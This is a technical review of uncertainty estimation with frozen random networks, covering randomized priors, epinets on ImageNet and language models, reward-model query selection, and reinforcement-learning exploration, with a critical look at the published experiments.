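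AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three familiar images have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar images have scores of 0.3 and 0.5. The unfamiliar image has the higher score in five of the six familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

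AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every uncertainty by the same number doesn't change it. The infinite-width theory therefore predicts that adding a frozen network with the same architecture as the trainable one won't improve AUROC, whatever the prior scale.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If familiar and unfamiliar scores both follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.95 means that a threshold catching 95% of unfamiliar inputs also flags about 25% of familiar ones. With an AUROC of 0.99, a threshold that catches 95% flags 5% of familiar inputs. If only one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, the detector with an AUROC of 0.95 flags about 260 familiar inputs for every unfamiliar one it catches.

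### Random-prior fitting on CIFAR-10

In a 2020 paper, Ciosek and colleagues directly compared random-prior fitting with plain ensembles. They trained each method on four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then tested whether its uncertainty separated those classes from the six withheld ones and from SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. The withheld classes are in principle harder to separate because their images come from the same collection as the training images.

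The table gives the range of AUROC across these tests.

| Method | One network | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random-prior fitting | 0.95–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.82–0.88 | 0.92–0.95 |

Ensembles with adversarial training reached 0.98–0.99. Adversarial training adds copies of the training images, slightly altered to increase the loss. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues included it as an optional part of their ensemble method. Random-prior fitting therefore beat the plain ensemble but not the stronger version with adversarial training.

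#### Was the comparison fair?

The gap is largest in the one-network column, where the plain "ensemble" is a single classifier, so there is no disagreement to measure. Ciosek and colleagues scored the ensembles by one minus the highest class probability in the averaged prediction. This score can be computed for a single network, but it mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

The benchmark compared random-prior fitting with the ensemble's confidence, not with the disagreement among its members. To see the difference, suppose two members classify images as cat or deer. For a blurred but familiar image, both give even odds. For an unfamiliar image, one gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives "deer" 0.9. The averaged prediction is even odds in both cases, so both images get a confidence score of 0.5. Disagreement, measured as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members'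 average entropy, is 0 for the first image and 0.37 for the second. Disagreement could have done better or worse than confidence in the benchmark. It separates these two images, but it misses unfamiliar images on which every member is unsure, which the averaged confidence can detect.

The column headings also leave out some of the computation. Random-prior fitting with one network needs a separate classifier as well, so it trains two networks where the plain ensemble trains one. Even so, it did at least as well as the plain ensemble of ten networks.

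#### The test with 75 images

On the full training set, the predictors did not fit their frozen targets exactly, so some uncertainty remained on familiar inputs. Ciosek and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only 75 training images, few enough for the predictors to reach near-zero error, and random-prior fitting had its clearest advantage in this setting.

This agrees with their concentration theorem, which requires the training error to vanish. But the result is of limited use to a developer with a large dataset, where the target is hard to fit. A classifier trained on 75 photographs is also likely to be poor, and the plain ensemble's score depends on the classifier's probabilities. The small dataset therefore hurts the plain ensemble and helps random-prior fitting, which ignores the labels.

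#### The scale of the frozen network

In another experiment, Ciosek and colleagues varied the scale of the frozen network's initial weights. The AUROC was fairly stable within about an order of magnitude. This fits the infinite-width formulas, in which rescaling a target with the same architecture as the predictor does not change the ordering of inputs.

#### Agreement and conflict with the proofs

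The infinite-width equivalence between random network distillation and ensembles explains why one random-prior model with many outputs can perform comparably to a large ensemble. The plain ensemble's scores improved as it grew, which narrowed the gap. The theory would predict this if the ensemble's small size had limited its scores.

The remaining gap at ten networks is harder to explain. The equivalence implies that random-prior fitting should approximate a plain ensemble, not beat it. But several conditions of the proof do not hold here. The classifiers train on labels with a different loss, the score is not the ensemble's variance, and the predictors have extra layers. Any of these differences could produce the gap.

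Another finite-width experiment conflicts more sharply with the random-prior results. In *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, ensembles whose members differed only in a frozen network did worse than chance at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, whereas random-prior fitting scored at least 0.95 on SVHN after training on four CIFAR-10 classes. The formulas for wide networks treat the two methods as nearly the same estimator. The experiments differ in architecture, training data and how they score inputs, but together they show that a frozen random network does not guarantee good detection of SVHN images.

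### The function δ against ordinary frozen networks

He and colleagues tested plain ensembles alongside two kinds of ensemble with added randomness. The first used the randomized priors of Osband and colleagues, in either the anchoring or the frozen-function version. In the second, each member added $\delta$, a fixed random function that supplies the variance a plain ensemble lacks relative to the NTK posterior.

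The smallest test has one input dimension, so the exact NTK posterior is available. The 20 training points lie in two clusters on the curve $x\sin x$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. Each ensemble has 20 members with two hidden layers of 512 units. The uncertainty of the ensemble with $\delta$ closely matches the exact posterior. The plain and anchored ensembles are both more confident than that posterior, and overconfident outside the clusters.

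Adding $\delta$ made the average prediction worse in small ensembles, because each member contains more randomness that training can't remove. But the uncertainty estimate was already close to the exact one at those sizes. He et al. suggest using separate networks for the mean and the uncertainty, as random-prior fitting does, but leave this for future work.

The larger tests have no exact answer. The table compares the ensembles with $\delta$ to plain ones.

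| Training and test data | On familiar data | On unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Flight delays from early 2008, tested on later flights | Slightly worse | Better, and more so as the shift grows |
| MNIST digits, tested with NotMNIST letters | About 0.2% more errors with ten members | Much better |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, tested with SVHN | Better | No clear difference |
| The same, with one label scale for every method | Slightly worse | Better |

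#### Flight delays

The flight dataset is in date order. He and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on the first 700,000 flights, then tested them on blocks of 100,000 flights starting at flights 700,000, 2 million, 3 million, 4 million and 5 million. They measured log-loss, which penalizes both prediction errors and inaccurate estimates of uncertainty.

The advantage did not grow steadily. Ensembles trained on the first 700,000 flights did better on the block at four million than on the one at three million, which He and colleagues attribute to a seasonal effect. Distance in time is therefore only a rough guide to how unfamiliar a flight is. Over all five blocks combined, the ensembles with $\delta$ had smaller errors at every level of confidence, and the difference was greatest among the most confident predictions.

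#### Digits and letters

For images, He and colleagues measured the error rate among predictions above a confidence threshold instead of AUROC. They mixed the familiar and unfamiliar test images and counted every prediction on an unfamiliar image as an error.

Suppose a test has 10,000 digits and 10,000 letters, and 9,900 digits and 4,000 letters pass the threshold. If 99 of those digits have the wrong label and every accepted letter counts as an error, the error rate is 4,099 out of 13,900, or 29%. If a better ensemble lets through only 2,000 letters because it is more uncertain about them, the rate falls to 2,099 out of 11,900, or 18%, even though it classifies the digits no better. Unlike AUROC, the error rate also depends on how many unfamiliar images the tester adds.

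At a confidence threshold of 0.6, ensembles of ten with $\delta$ had error rates more than 15% lower than all the baselines, including the randomized priors. Their results were also close to those of the exact posterior for infinitely wide networks on both digits and letters. This agreement is the experiments' best evidence that the infinite-width theory can predict behaviour on real unfamiliar images, though the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 200 units, and digits are an easy task.

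The poor results of the randomized priors also fit the theory, in which an ordinary frozen network changes only the size of the plain ensemble's uncertainty, whereas $\delta$ changes its shape.

#### Photographs and the scale of the labels

On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues trained ten-layer convolutional networks and found no clear difference on unfamiliar images between plain ensembles, randomized priors and ensembles with $\delta$. On familiar images, the frozen-function version of randomized priors and the ensembles with $\delta$ tied for the lowest error.

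The outcome depended on $\kappa$, the large number used as the correct class's label when classification is treated as regression. In the main experiment, they chose $\kappa$ separately for each method, taking the value with the best validation accuracy from a small range around the size of that method's outputs before training. Methods whose outputs varied more before training therefore got larger labels.

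The earlier example of a wide network with one training input gives an idea of how much this matters. The calculation below is derived from that example and is not one that He and colleagues report. A plain network starts with variance 1, and a network with $\delta$ or with an ordinary frozen network of prior scale 1 starts with variance 2. If $\kappa^2$ grows in proportion to the starting variance, the uncertainty relative to the labels is the trained variance divided by the starting variance:

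| Angle from the training input | Plain | Ordinary frozen network | With δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 60° | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 60 degrees, $\delta$ makes the variance 2.4 times as large without this adjustment and about 20% larger with it. At 180 degrees, the adjusted variance does not increase. The ordinary frozen network shows no gain at any angle, because the larger labels cancel its larger variance.

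When He and colleagues instead used the same label scale for every method, chosen to suit the networks with $\delta$, the ensembles with $\delta$ detected house numbers better than the baselines but did slightly worse on familiar photographs. This test is not obviously fairer, because they did not tune $\kappa$ or the scale of the initial weights. Adjusting the label scale for each method can't fully explain the tie either, since they also did this in the MNIST experiment, where $\delta$ still helped.

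A developer who chooses settings by accuracy on familiar data can remove most of the extra uncertainty on unfamiliar data without noticing. He et al. found a trade-off between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data throughout their experiments.

### Operator networks and physical equations

Physical simulations can show how wrong a numerical prediction is on an input unlike the training data, because a numerical solver supplies the correct answer for any input. Image benchmarks can show that an input comes from another dataset, but not the size of the error. Yang, Kissas and Perdikaris used simulations to measure this error in *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors*, which applies frozen networks to deep operator networks (networks that map one function to another).

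For example, such a network might take the force on an object over time and predict the object's velocity. One part, the branch network, reads the input function at a fixed set of points. Another part, the trunk network, reads the location at which the user wants the answer. The prediction is the sum of the products of their outputs:

$$\sum_i \big[b_i(u) + \beta\,b^*_i(u)\big]\,\big[t_i(y) + \beta\,t^*_i(y)\big].$$

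Here $u$ is the input function, $y$ is the location, $b_i$ and $t_i$ are the trainable outputs, $b^*_i$ and $t^*_i$ are the frozen outputs, and $\beta$ is the prior scale.

Multiplying out the brackets gives terms in which a frozen output multiplies a trainable one, so training can shrink or enlarge the random part, which it can't do when a frozen function is added to the final output. The lower bound for randomized prior functions relies on a random term that training can't change, so it doesn't carry over directly. The product also makes the method more sensitive to a large prior scale, since the term containing both frozen outputs grows with $\beta^2$.

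Yang and colleagues compared $\beta = 1$ with 0.1, 0.5 and 10. They found that the results changed little for values around 1. Much larger values made the uncertainty increasingly conservative and the data harder to fit.

#### Worst-case errors

The simplest problem is to learn integration. Given a function $u(x)$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the model predicts the function $s(x)$ whose derivative is $u(x)$, with $s(0) = 0$. Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 training functions from Gaussian processes with ten different output scales, from 0.01 to 100, and measured the largest relative error over a test set drawn the same way.

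| Networks in the ensemble | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest relative error | 26.9% | 20.1% | 8.3% | 9.9% | 6.3% | 4.4% | 5.0% |

The worst error falls by a factor of six as the ensemble grows from one network to 32, then levels off. Most or all of this gain probably comes from averaging, because a single network with a frozen part had about the same worst error as an ordinary operator network without one, around 25%. Averaging a plain ensemble would also cancel many independent errors. The baseline is a single network, so the result does not show that frozen networks outperform plain ensembles.

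#### Does the uncertainty follow the error?

On the integration problem, uncertainty was larger for test functions with larger errors and small for accurate predictions. This is useful evidence because the errors are known exactly, but the test functions came from the same distribution as the training functions.

The evidence for inputs unlike the training data comes from a single case. Yang and colleagues trained an ensemble on a reaction-diffusion equation, which describes a substance that spreads and reacts at the same time. One test function had a relative error of 5.5%, the highest in the test set, and its solution looked quite different from most of the others. The ensemble's uncertainty was much higher for this function than for typical examples, as desired. But we can't estimate a detection rate from one outlier, and this one stood out partly because of its high error.

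They also trained on Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, and on weather records, where the task was to predict air pressure from air temperature over the Earth's surface. For Burgers' equation, the uncertainty was larger where the prediction was less accurate. For the weather data, it was larger where the pressure varied rapidly with location.

Methods that use frozen networks can generally train many small networks in parallel on one graphics processor with little extra time for each. Training 64 operator networks took about four times as long as training one, and 512 finished within half an hour on the integration problem. For models of this size, a developer has little reason to stop at five members, and a much larger ensemble largely removes the sampling error of the variance estimate.

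### The baseline in recent work

The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls plain ensembles the "de facto gold standard" and reports that they consistently outperform approximate Bayesian methods on calibration, accuracy and OOD detection. It adds that this apparent advantage narrows once the individual members are calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often they are right.

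Results on CIFAR-10 against SVHN depend heavily on the set-up. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained ensembles of ResNet-18 classifiers and measured an AUROC above 0.92, with a false positive rate of about 20% at the threshold that catches 95% of positives. The plain ensembles in the *Disentangling* experiments did barely better than chance on the same pair of datasets. Changing the architecture, training and score can therefore affect the result by much more than the 0.02 to 0.05 that separates random-prior fitting from plain ensembles of ten. The confidence interval for the ResNet ensembles was roughly ±0.01 over five random seeds, so a difference of about 0.01 is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

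*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* found that the ensembles that performed well on house numbers gave unreliable probabilities on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. Their accuracy fell from 95% to 58%, and their expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from less than 1% to about 21%. These results leave room for a method that keeps uncertainty high on damaged images, but the paper did not test randomized priors. It compared single networks, dropout, plain ensembles and BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights.

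#### Plain ensembles sometimes disagree too much

The argument for frozen networks assumes that plain ensembles can agree where they have no data, but tests on tabular data show that this does not always happen. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) picked two important features in each dataset, removed the rows with the highest or lowest 2.5% of values from training, and tested on those rows.

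On the California dataset, the plain ensemble's average disagreement rose from 0.001 on familiar rows to 0.386 on the removed ones. On the Diabetes dataset, it rose only from 0.000 to 0.001. The ensemble's accuracy on the removed rows there was about the same as before, so little extra uncertainty may have been appropriate.

On California, the ensemble seems to have been too uncertain. Its root mean squared error rose from 0.097 to about 0.18 on the removed rows, which is a mean squared error of about 0.03. Its average predicted variance, including label noise, was 0.417, about 13 times the mean squared error. A few extreme rows could account for much of that average. Adding a frozen network would raise the variance further, and too little disagreement among the ensemble members was not the problem on either dataset.

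BatchEnsemble, whose members share weights, had the same typical error on the removed California rows as the plain ensemble, but its disagreement was only 0.073. Blørstad and colleagues found that the plain ensemble's log-loss was only slightly better, so large differences in disagreement can have a small effect on the overall score.

#### Adding variation within each member

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tested another way to add variation, replacing each ordinary ensemble member with an approximate Bayesian network that produces its own range of predictions. In small ensembles, this improved predictions on familiar data and raised AUROC. With 10 or 20 members, AUROC was still higher than a plain ensemble's, but predictions on familiar data were worse.

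This method has no frozen networks, yet it shows the same trade-off He and colleagues found with $\delta$. This suggests that some of the gains on unfamiliar data come from extra spread of any kind, so a fair test of a frozen network would compare it with other ways of adding the same amount of spread. The best approximation for OOD detection also varied with the dataset and architecture, so a better result on one pair of datasets is weak evidence for a general ranking.

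#### Choosing which data to label

Frozen networks are still used in systems that choose which examples to label next. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) includes Ensemble+, a model made of 100 networks, each with two hidden layers of 50 units. Each network is paired with a frozen network that has the same architecture but different random weights, and trains on its own bootstrap sample with a weight penalty.

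*A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* says the two additions maintain diversity on unseen data and are crucial for improving on plain ensembles. Ensemble+ combines them, so its performance doesn't show how much the frozen networks contribute. Dwaracherla and colleagues separated the two in synthetic tests and found that most of the gain usually came from the frozen networks. Labelling is closer to those tests of joint prediction than to OOD detection, because the system chooses from a pool of examples and benefits from knowing which of their labels are related.

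## Epinets on large pretrained models

A developer can attach an epinet to a large pretrained network. On photographs, this greatly improves joint predictions of several labels but barely changes predictions for single images. The network with the epinet is only slightly better than the original at recognising images from outside the training classes. In language models, related designs have reduced the number of labels needed, but this is a less direct test of uncertainty far from the training data.

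### ImageNet classifiers

In the epinet paper, Osband and colleagues started from four residual networks (ResNets), with 50, 101, 152 and 200 layers, trained to classify images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ResNets' weights stayed frozen while the epinets trained. The fixed part of each epinet included small random convolutional networks that took the image's pixels as input. Judging by the layer sizes, the epinet's learnable network for a ResNet-50 has about 1.6 million weights, compared with about 25 million in the ResNet.

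The main baseline was a plain ensemble of up to 100 ResNet-50s, each trained separately.

| Measure on ImageNet test images | Effect of adding an epinet | Effect of adding more ResNet-50s |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | Almost none | Smaller gain than from a deeper ResNet |
| Log-loss, one label | Almost none | Smaller gain than from a deeper ResNet |
| Joint log-loss, ten labels | Much lower than for the ensemble of 100 | Steady improvement |

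Osband and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ensembles of up to 100 ResNet-18s. More draws of the index kept improving the joint loss even beyond 1,000, but no number of draws improved the one-label loss.

They also tuned four other methods for joint log-loss without letting the one-label loss get worse than its published value. Dropout noticeably improved joint log-loss but needed ten passes through the network, and it did worse than an ensemble that used the same computation. A method that adds an approximate Gaussian process to the last layer could not match an ensemble of ten. Training one network to act as several gave no benefit beyond its better one-label predictions.

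The fourth method learns how much random noise to add to each image's class scores. It performed nearly as well as the ensemble of 100 but clearly worse than the epinet. Osband and colleagues point out that it can be written as a particular kind of epinet, but it contains no frozen random network. Some of the gain in joint loss may therefore come just from letting the class scores vary with a random index.

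#### What the joint score rewards

The ImageNet test uses dyadic sampling, so each batch of ten consists of copies of two images. Every copy of an image has the same label. Any uncertainty about a repeated image therefore counts as epistemic, since seeing the label of one copy would reveal the labels of the others.

Suppose a batch contains two images, each repeated five times, and a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 on both. If its predictions don't vary with the index, the joint log-loss is $-10\ln 0.7$, or 3.57. In another model, 70% of the index draws give the correct class with certainty and the rest give a wrong class with certainty, independently for the two images. Its loss on a single label is the same, but its joint loss is $-2\ln 0.7$, or 0.71.

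A model can thus cut its joint loss by a factor of five by treating all its uncertainty as epistemic, without any information about how far an image is from the training data. This explanation fits one of the sensitivity tests, in which Osband and colleagues divided the trained model's class scores by a temperature below 1. The lower temperature makes each draw's prediction more certain, so more of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between draws. The joint loss improved more than any other measure did.

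A model could exploit the exact repetition, so Osband and colleagues also ran a version of the test that randomly crops and flips each copy. The epinet kept its large advantage, which shows that the result doesn't depend on identical pixels. However, the copies still share a label and resemble the training images.

The comparison also left out ensembles with frozen networks, which did much better than plain ensembles on synthetic data. So it doesn't show how an epinet compares with the larger method it is meant to replace.

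### What the proofs cover

No theorem shows that an epinet on frozen features is conservative, and the lower bound derived earlier holds only on average over many random choices of the fixed part. The pixel-reading networks in the ImageNet epinet could respond to differences that the ResNet's features miss, but Osband and colleagues' sensitivity tests measured loss on ordinary ImageNet images, so they don't show whether those networks help on unfamiliar images.

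### Images unlike the training data

In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested the same trained epinets, without retraining, on three image sets designed to be difficult for ImageNet classifiers. They used the four ResNets and ensembles of up to 30 ResNet-50s as baselines.

| Image set | Contents | Epinet compared with its own ResNet, single images | Ten labels together |
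|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs of known classes, selected because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong | Similar accuracy, better calibration, slightly lower log-loss | Large improvement |
| ImageNet-O | Images from outside the 1,000 training classes | Better detection, but not much better than chance | Not measured |
| ImageNet-C | Ordinary test images with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity | Similar error, slightly better calibration, no gain in log-loss | Large improvement |

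On ImageNet-A, the epinet's accuracy was below 10%. A larger ResNet improved the one-label log-loss about as much as adding an epinet did.

The epinets also beat the ensembles on the single-image measures, but much of that advantage came from their base ResNets. Lu and colleagues compared models by total size, and the larger epinet models used deeper ResNets, while the larger ensembles used more ResNet-50s. On ImageNet-A, the epinets were about as accurate as their base ResNets alone, and both were more accurate than the ensembles. The images in that set were selected to fool a ResNet-50, so adding more ResNet-50s helps especially little. On ImageNet-C, larger ensembles were worse calibrated, though adjusting the temperature helped those with more than three members.

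#### Detecting foreign classes

ImageNet-O is the most direct test of whether an epinet signals unfamiliar inputs. The detector should rank the foreign images in ImageNet-O as more suspicious than ordinary test images. Lu and colleagues scored this ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged images that are foreign and recall is the share of foreign images that get flagged. A random ranking scores the proportion of foreign images in the test, so if a third of the images are foreign, chance level is about 0.33.

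The epinets scored higher than the ResNets, which scored higher than the ensembles, but all three were close to chance. The ResNets and ensembles were on average more confident about the foreign images than about the ordinary ones. The epinets did slightly better, but their confidence was barely useful for telling the two groups apart.

The ranking used the highest class probability after averaging over 1,000 draws of the index. It did not use the variation between draws, which is the epinet's estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A score based on that variation might rank the images better.

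There is a limit to how much better it could do, because high average confidence leaves little room for the draws to disagree. If a class's probability averages $P$ over the draws, its variance is at most $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5 but only about 0.05 when $P$ is 0.95. So when the epinet classifies a foreign image with high average confidence, nearly all the draws must agree, and the frozen networks have not kept the uncertainty high.

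The models' confidence was more reasonable on the other two sets. On ImageNet-A, their average confidence was between 34% and 42%, and they gave a wrong label with more than 95% confidence to fewer than 5% of the images. On ImageNet-C, their confidence fell steadily as the corruption became more severe. The ResNets without epinets showed both patterns too, so the frozen networks don't explain them.

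Lu and colleagues conclude that epinets are "far from the complete solution" to distribution shift. They suggest that the model needs a stronger prior, for example through data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images. They evaluated existing models and left the effect of different training runs for later work, so small differences between an epinet and its ResNet might disappear if the models were retrained.

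### Choosing which examples to label

An epinet can also help a developer choose which examples to label. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2022) tested this with BERT, a language model with just over 100 million weights, on eight classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark of language understanding.

The epinet took only BERT's last hidden layer and a 10-dimensional index as input. Its learnable and frozen parts were small networks of the same form, and the prior scale was 1. BERT continued to train, unlike the ImageNet classifiers.

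At each step, the procedure drew 40 random candidates and trained on the four with the highest priority, which required a label only if the example didn't already have one. One priority was the variance of the predicted class probabilities:

$$\sum_c \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(p(c \mid x, z) - p(c \mid x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the average of $p(c \mid x, z)$ over the index. Another was the information-based measure of disagreement used for classifiers, and the two performed almost identically.

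Osband and colleagues trained the baseline BERT models on random subsets of the labels, from 1% to 100%. For each subset, they tuned the batch size and learning rate and chose the best stopping point in hindsight, which makes the baseline strong. Averaged over the tasks, the epinet matched the baseline's full-data performance with half the labels.

Several controls help to explain the saving:

- With randomly chosen examples, the epinet did much worse and on many tasks never matched the baseline.
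- An epinet trained by ordinary supervised learning was no more accurate than plain BERT on MNLI, the largest task.
- Plain BERT, when it prioritised examples with uncertain class probabilities, never reached the baseline's full-data accuracy on MNLI.
- Dropout and an ensemble of classification heads on BERT also saved many labels, but with more computation.

The saving therefore comes mostly from the choice of examples, and uncertainty estimates without a frozen network can provide a good part of that saving. The role of epistemic uncertainty is less clear because, on MNLI, an epinet that prioritised examples by ordinary class probabilities also beat the baseline, though by less than one that prioritised by disagreement. Osband and colleagues explain that MNLI has few noisy labels, so the examples with uncertain class probabilities are largely the ones where more data would help.

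The candidates all came from the benchmark's training sets, and the test data came from the same tasks. The label savings show that the epinet ranked familiar kinds of examples usefully, but they are little evidence of how it would handle text unlike the candidates.

### Choosing which responses to compare

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. People compare two responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model also estimates its uncertainty, developers can ask people to compare the most informative pairs.

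*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* tests this idea with a reward model closely related to the epinet. The model consists of ten small networks, or heads, that take the last-layer features of Gemini Nano, a frozen language model, as input. It uses the anchoring penalty instead of fixed random networks.

For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate responses, and one of four rules picked two of them for comparison:

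- **Passive sampling** takes two responses at random.
- **Boltzmann exploration** uses a single reward estimate and favours responses with high predicted reward.
- **Infomax** picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most between heads.
- **Double Thompson sampling** picks the favourite response of one randomly chosen head, then draws further heads until one has a different favourite.

Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about 3,000 queries to match what passive sampling achieved with 30,000. Infomax did well early but fell far behind later, possibly because it uses queries on responses that feedback has already shown to be poor. Infomax and double Thompson sampling used the same kind of reward model, so a good uncertainty estimate is not enough by itself.

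The pattern seen on ImageNet also appeared in the reward models. After 40,000 queries, the ten heads and a single head had similar one-label losses, but the ten heads had a much lower joint loss.

A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and fitted to real human preferences simulated the human raters. Two simulated ratings of the same pair agreed about 62% of the time on average, which corresponds to a preference split of roughly 75 to 25. The amount of noise also varied between pairs. In the synthetic tests of Dwaracherla and colleagues, bootstrapping helped most under such conditions, but the loss for these ten heads neither resamples nor perturbs the labels.

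#### A larger test with frozen networks

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) returned to explicit frozen networks. Its reward model starts from Gemma, a language model with nine billion weights, and adds a main head and 100 pairs of small networks. The pairs share the large network and form an ensemble with randomized prior functions. The extra parts increase the number of parameters by well under 5%. Only the main head's training changes the shared network.

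For each prompt, the system generated 16 responses and asked a simulated rater to choose between the pair with the largest variance in predicted preference. It updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a standard offline method that used 200,000.

That tenfold saving combines the effects of several changes. The offline method collected all its choices on responses from the original language model, while the new system kept improving the model as it collected choices. The new system also added a small positive constant to the training signal, which prevented the sudden loss of performance common in continual training. Asghari and colleagues tested a version that had these two changes but picked pairs at random, and picking pairs by uncertainty did better. They did not test the same ensemble without its frozen networks,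 so how much those networks contributed is unknown.

The abstract also projects a 1,000-fold saving with a million choices. This estimate extends a fitted curve for the offline method to a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as in the experiments, which had 200,000 training prompts with one choice each. It therefore deserves much less weight than the measured result.

In one example of how the frozen networks work with pretrained features, the prompt asked whether a comment had positive or negative sentiment. The pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral." Asghari and colleagues chose these pairs with the reward model's initial parameters, before it had seen any choices. The difference in variance therefore came from random networks applied to Gemma's features, probably because Gemma gives answers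 with the same meaning similar features. This helps avoid asking for choices between equivalent answers, but it also makes the variance depend on which differences the pretrained features preserve.

### Later uses and replication

*Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) attaches an epinet to BERT to choose which examples to label. Both the frozen and the learnable part of the epinet read the final hidden layer. The design is close to that of the GLUE experiment, but the task and languages are different. *E-PINNs* (2025) adds an epinet to physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy physical equations. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) uses one for exploration in GFlowNets, which learn to generate objects with probability proportional to a reward.

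The ImageNet, GLUE and human-feedback results all come from DeepMind, and Benjamin Van Roy is an author of all five papers. Replication by a separate group would therefore be more useful than another application, which wouldn't check the original numbers. The ImageNet code and trained weights are public, and someone could also use them to rank the ImageNet-O images by how much the prediction varies with the index, a score that Lu and colleagues did not use.

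## Results from reinforcement learning and robotics

Exploration tests an agent's uncertainty estimates indirectly, through its total reward, called the return. If every member of the agent's ensemble wrongly predicts that an unvisited state has no value, the agent never goes there, never collects the data that would correct the mistake, and earns a low return.

*Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2023) gives an example in which a system recommends content from two genres, and the user responds only after $T$ recommendations in a row from the right genre. An agent that picks genres at random needs about $2^T$ users, which is 1,024 for ten recommendations and about a million for twenty. Tracking uncertainty about the immediate response doesn't help, because that response is zero for both genres. An agent that draws one guess about the total future reward and follows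 it until the user leaves needs at most two users on average, whatever $T$ is. The example favors this agent, since its prior already assumes that only consistent sequences earn a reward.

### How uncertainty passes between states

In bootstrapped Q-learning with prior functions, each ensemble member learns from its own targets, and its frozen function appears in both the target and the prediction. Both details matter when, for example, state A leads to state B without a reward and the agent has not yet tried any action in B. Three members value B at $-1$, 0 and 4. Without discounting, A is worth as much as B, so the uncertainty about A should equal the uncertainty about B.

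If each member trains on its own target, the three values for A also become $-1$, 0 and 4. If all three train on the average target, they all predict 1 and the uncertainty about A disappears. Osband and colleagues proved in 2018 that a common loss for Bayesian value networks has this flaw, giving A a variance of zero even when the uncertainty at B is estimated perfectly.

Leaving the frozen function out of the target would have a similar effect. If 3.5 of the third member's value of 4 comes from its frozen network, A would receive only the remaining 0.5. Leaving the frozen function out of the prediction would instead prevent training from cancelling it at familiar states.

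### The 2018 experiments

#### A grid with one rewarding path

The first test is a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. The agent starts at the top left, falls one row per step and moves left or right. Each move to the right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, and reaching the right edge gives a reward of 1. Moving right at every step gives a total of 0.99, and every other path gives zero or less. The action that moves the agent right differs between cells, so repeating one action doesn't work. At $N = 60$ there are about $10^{18}$ possible action sequences.

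Osband and colleagues tested problem sizes from 5 to 60 with 20 ensemble members, five random seeds and up to 500,000 episodes. They counted a problem as learned when the average shortfall from the best return fell below 0.9 per episode. To meet this criterion, an agent must succeed in at least 9% of its episodes.

| Ensemble | What supplies the prior | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap only | Nothing | Failed to scale to large grids |
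| Bootstrap with a weight penalty | A pull towards each member's starting weights | Failed to scale to large grids |
| Bootstrap with frozen networks | A random function added to each output | Scaled to large grids, with learning time growing roughly as $N^3$ |

All three did much better than an agent that explores by occasionally taking random actions. Larger ensembles solved larger grids, but the benefit levelled off early. Dropout and NoisyNet, which injects noise into a network's weights, both scaled poorly.

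Another control was an agent that was given exact counts of its visits to each state and a bonus for reaching rarely visited ones. It learned much more slowly than the ensemble with frozen networks, whatever the size of the bonus, so recognising unfamiliar states perfectly is not enough for fast learning. Osband and colleagues suggest that agents of this type are inefficient at passing uncertainty back over many steps.

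The grid input has one number per cell, 1 for the agent's current position and 0 elsewhere, so a new cell is equally similar to every visited cell. The results therefore give little evidence about whether a frozen network would keep uncertainty high on an unfamiliar image that resembles a familiar one.

#### Why the frozen network beat the weight penalty

The two kinds of prior are equivalent for linear models, so their different results must come from nonlinearity, imperfect training or the settings. Osband and colleagues point to networks having far more weights than outputs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the linear equivalence holds for any number of weights.

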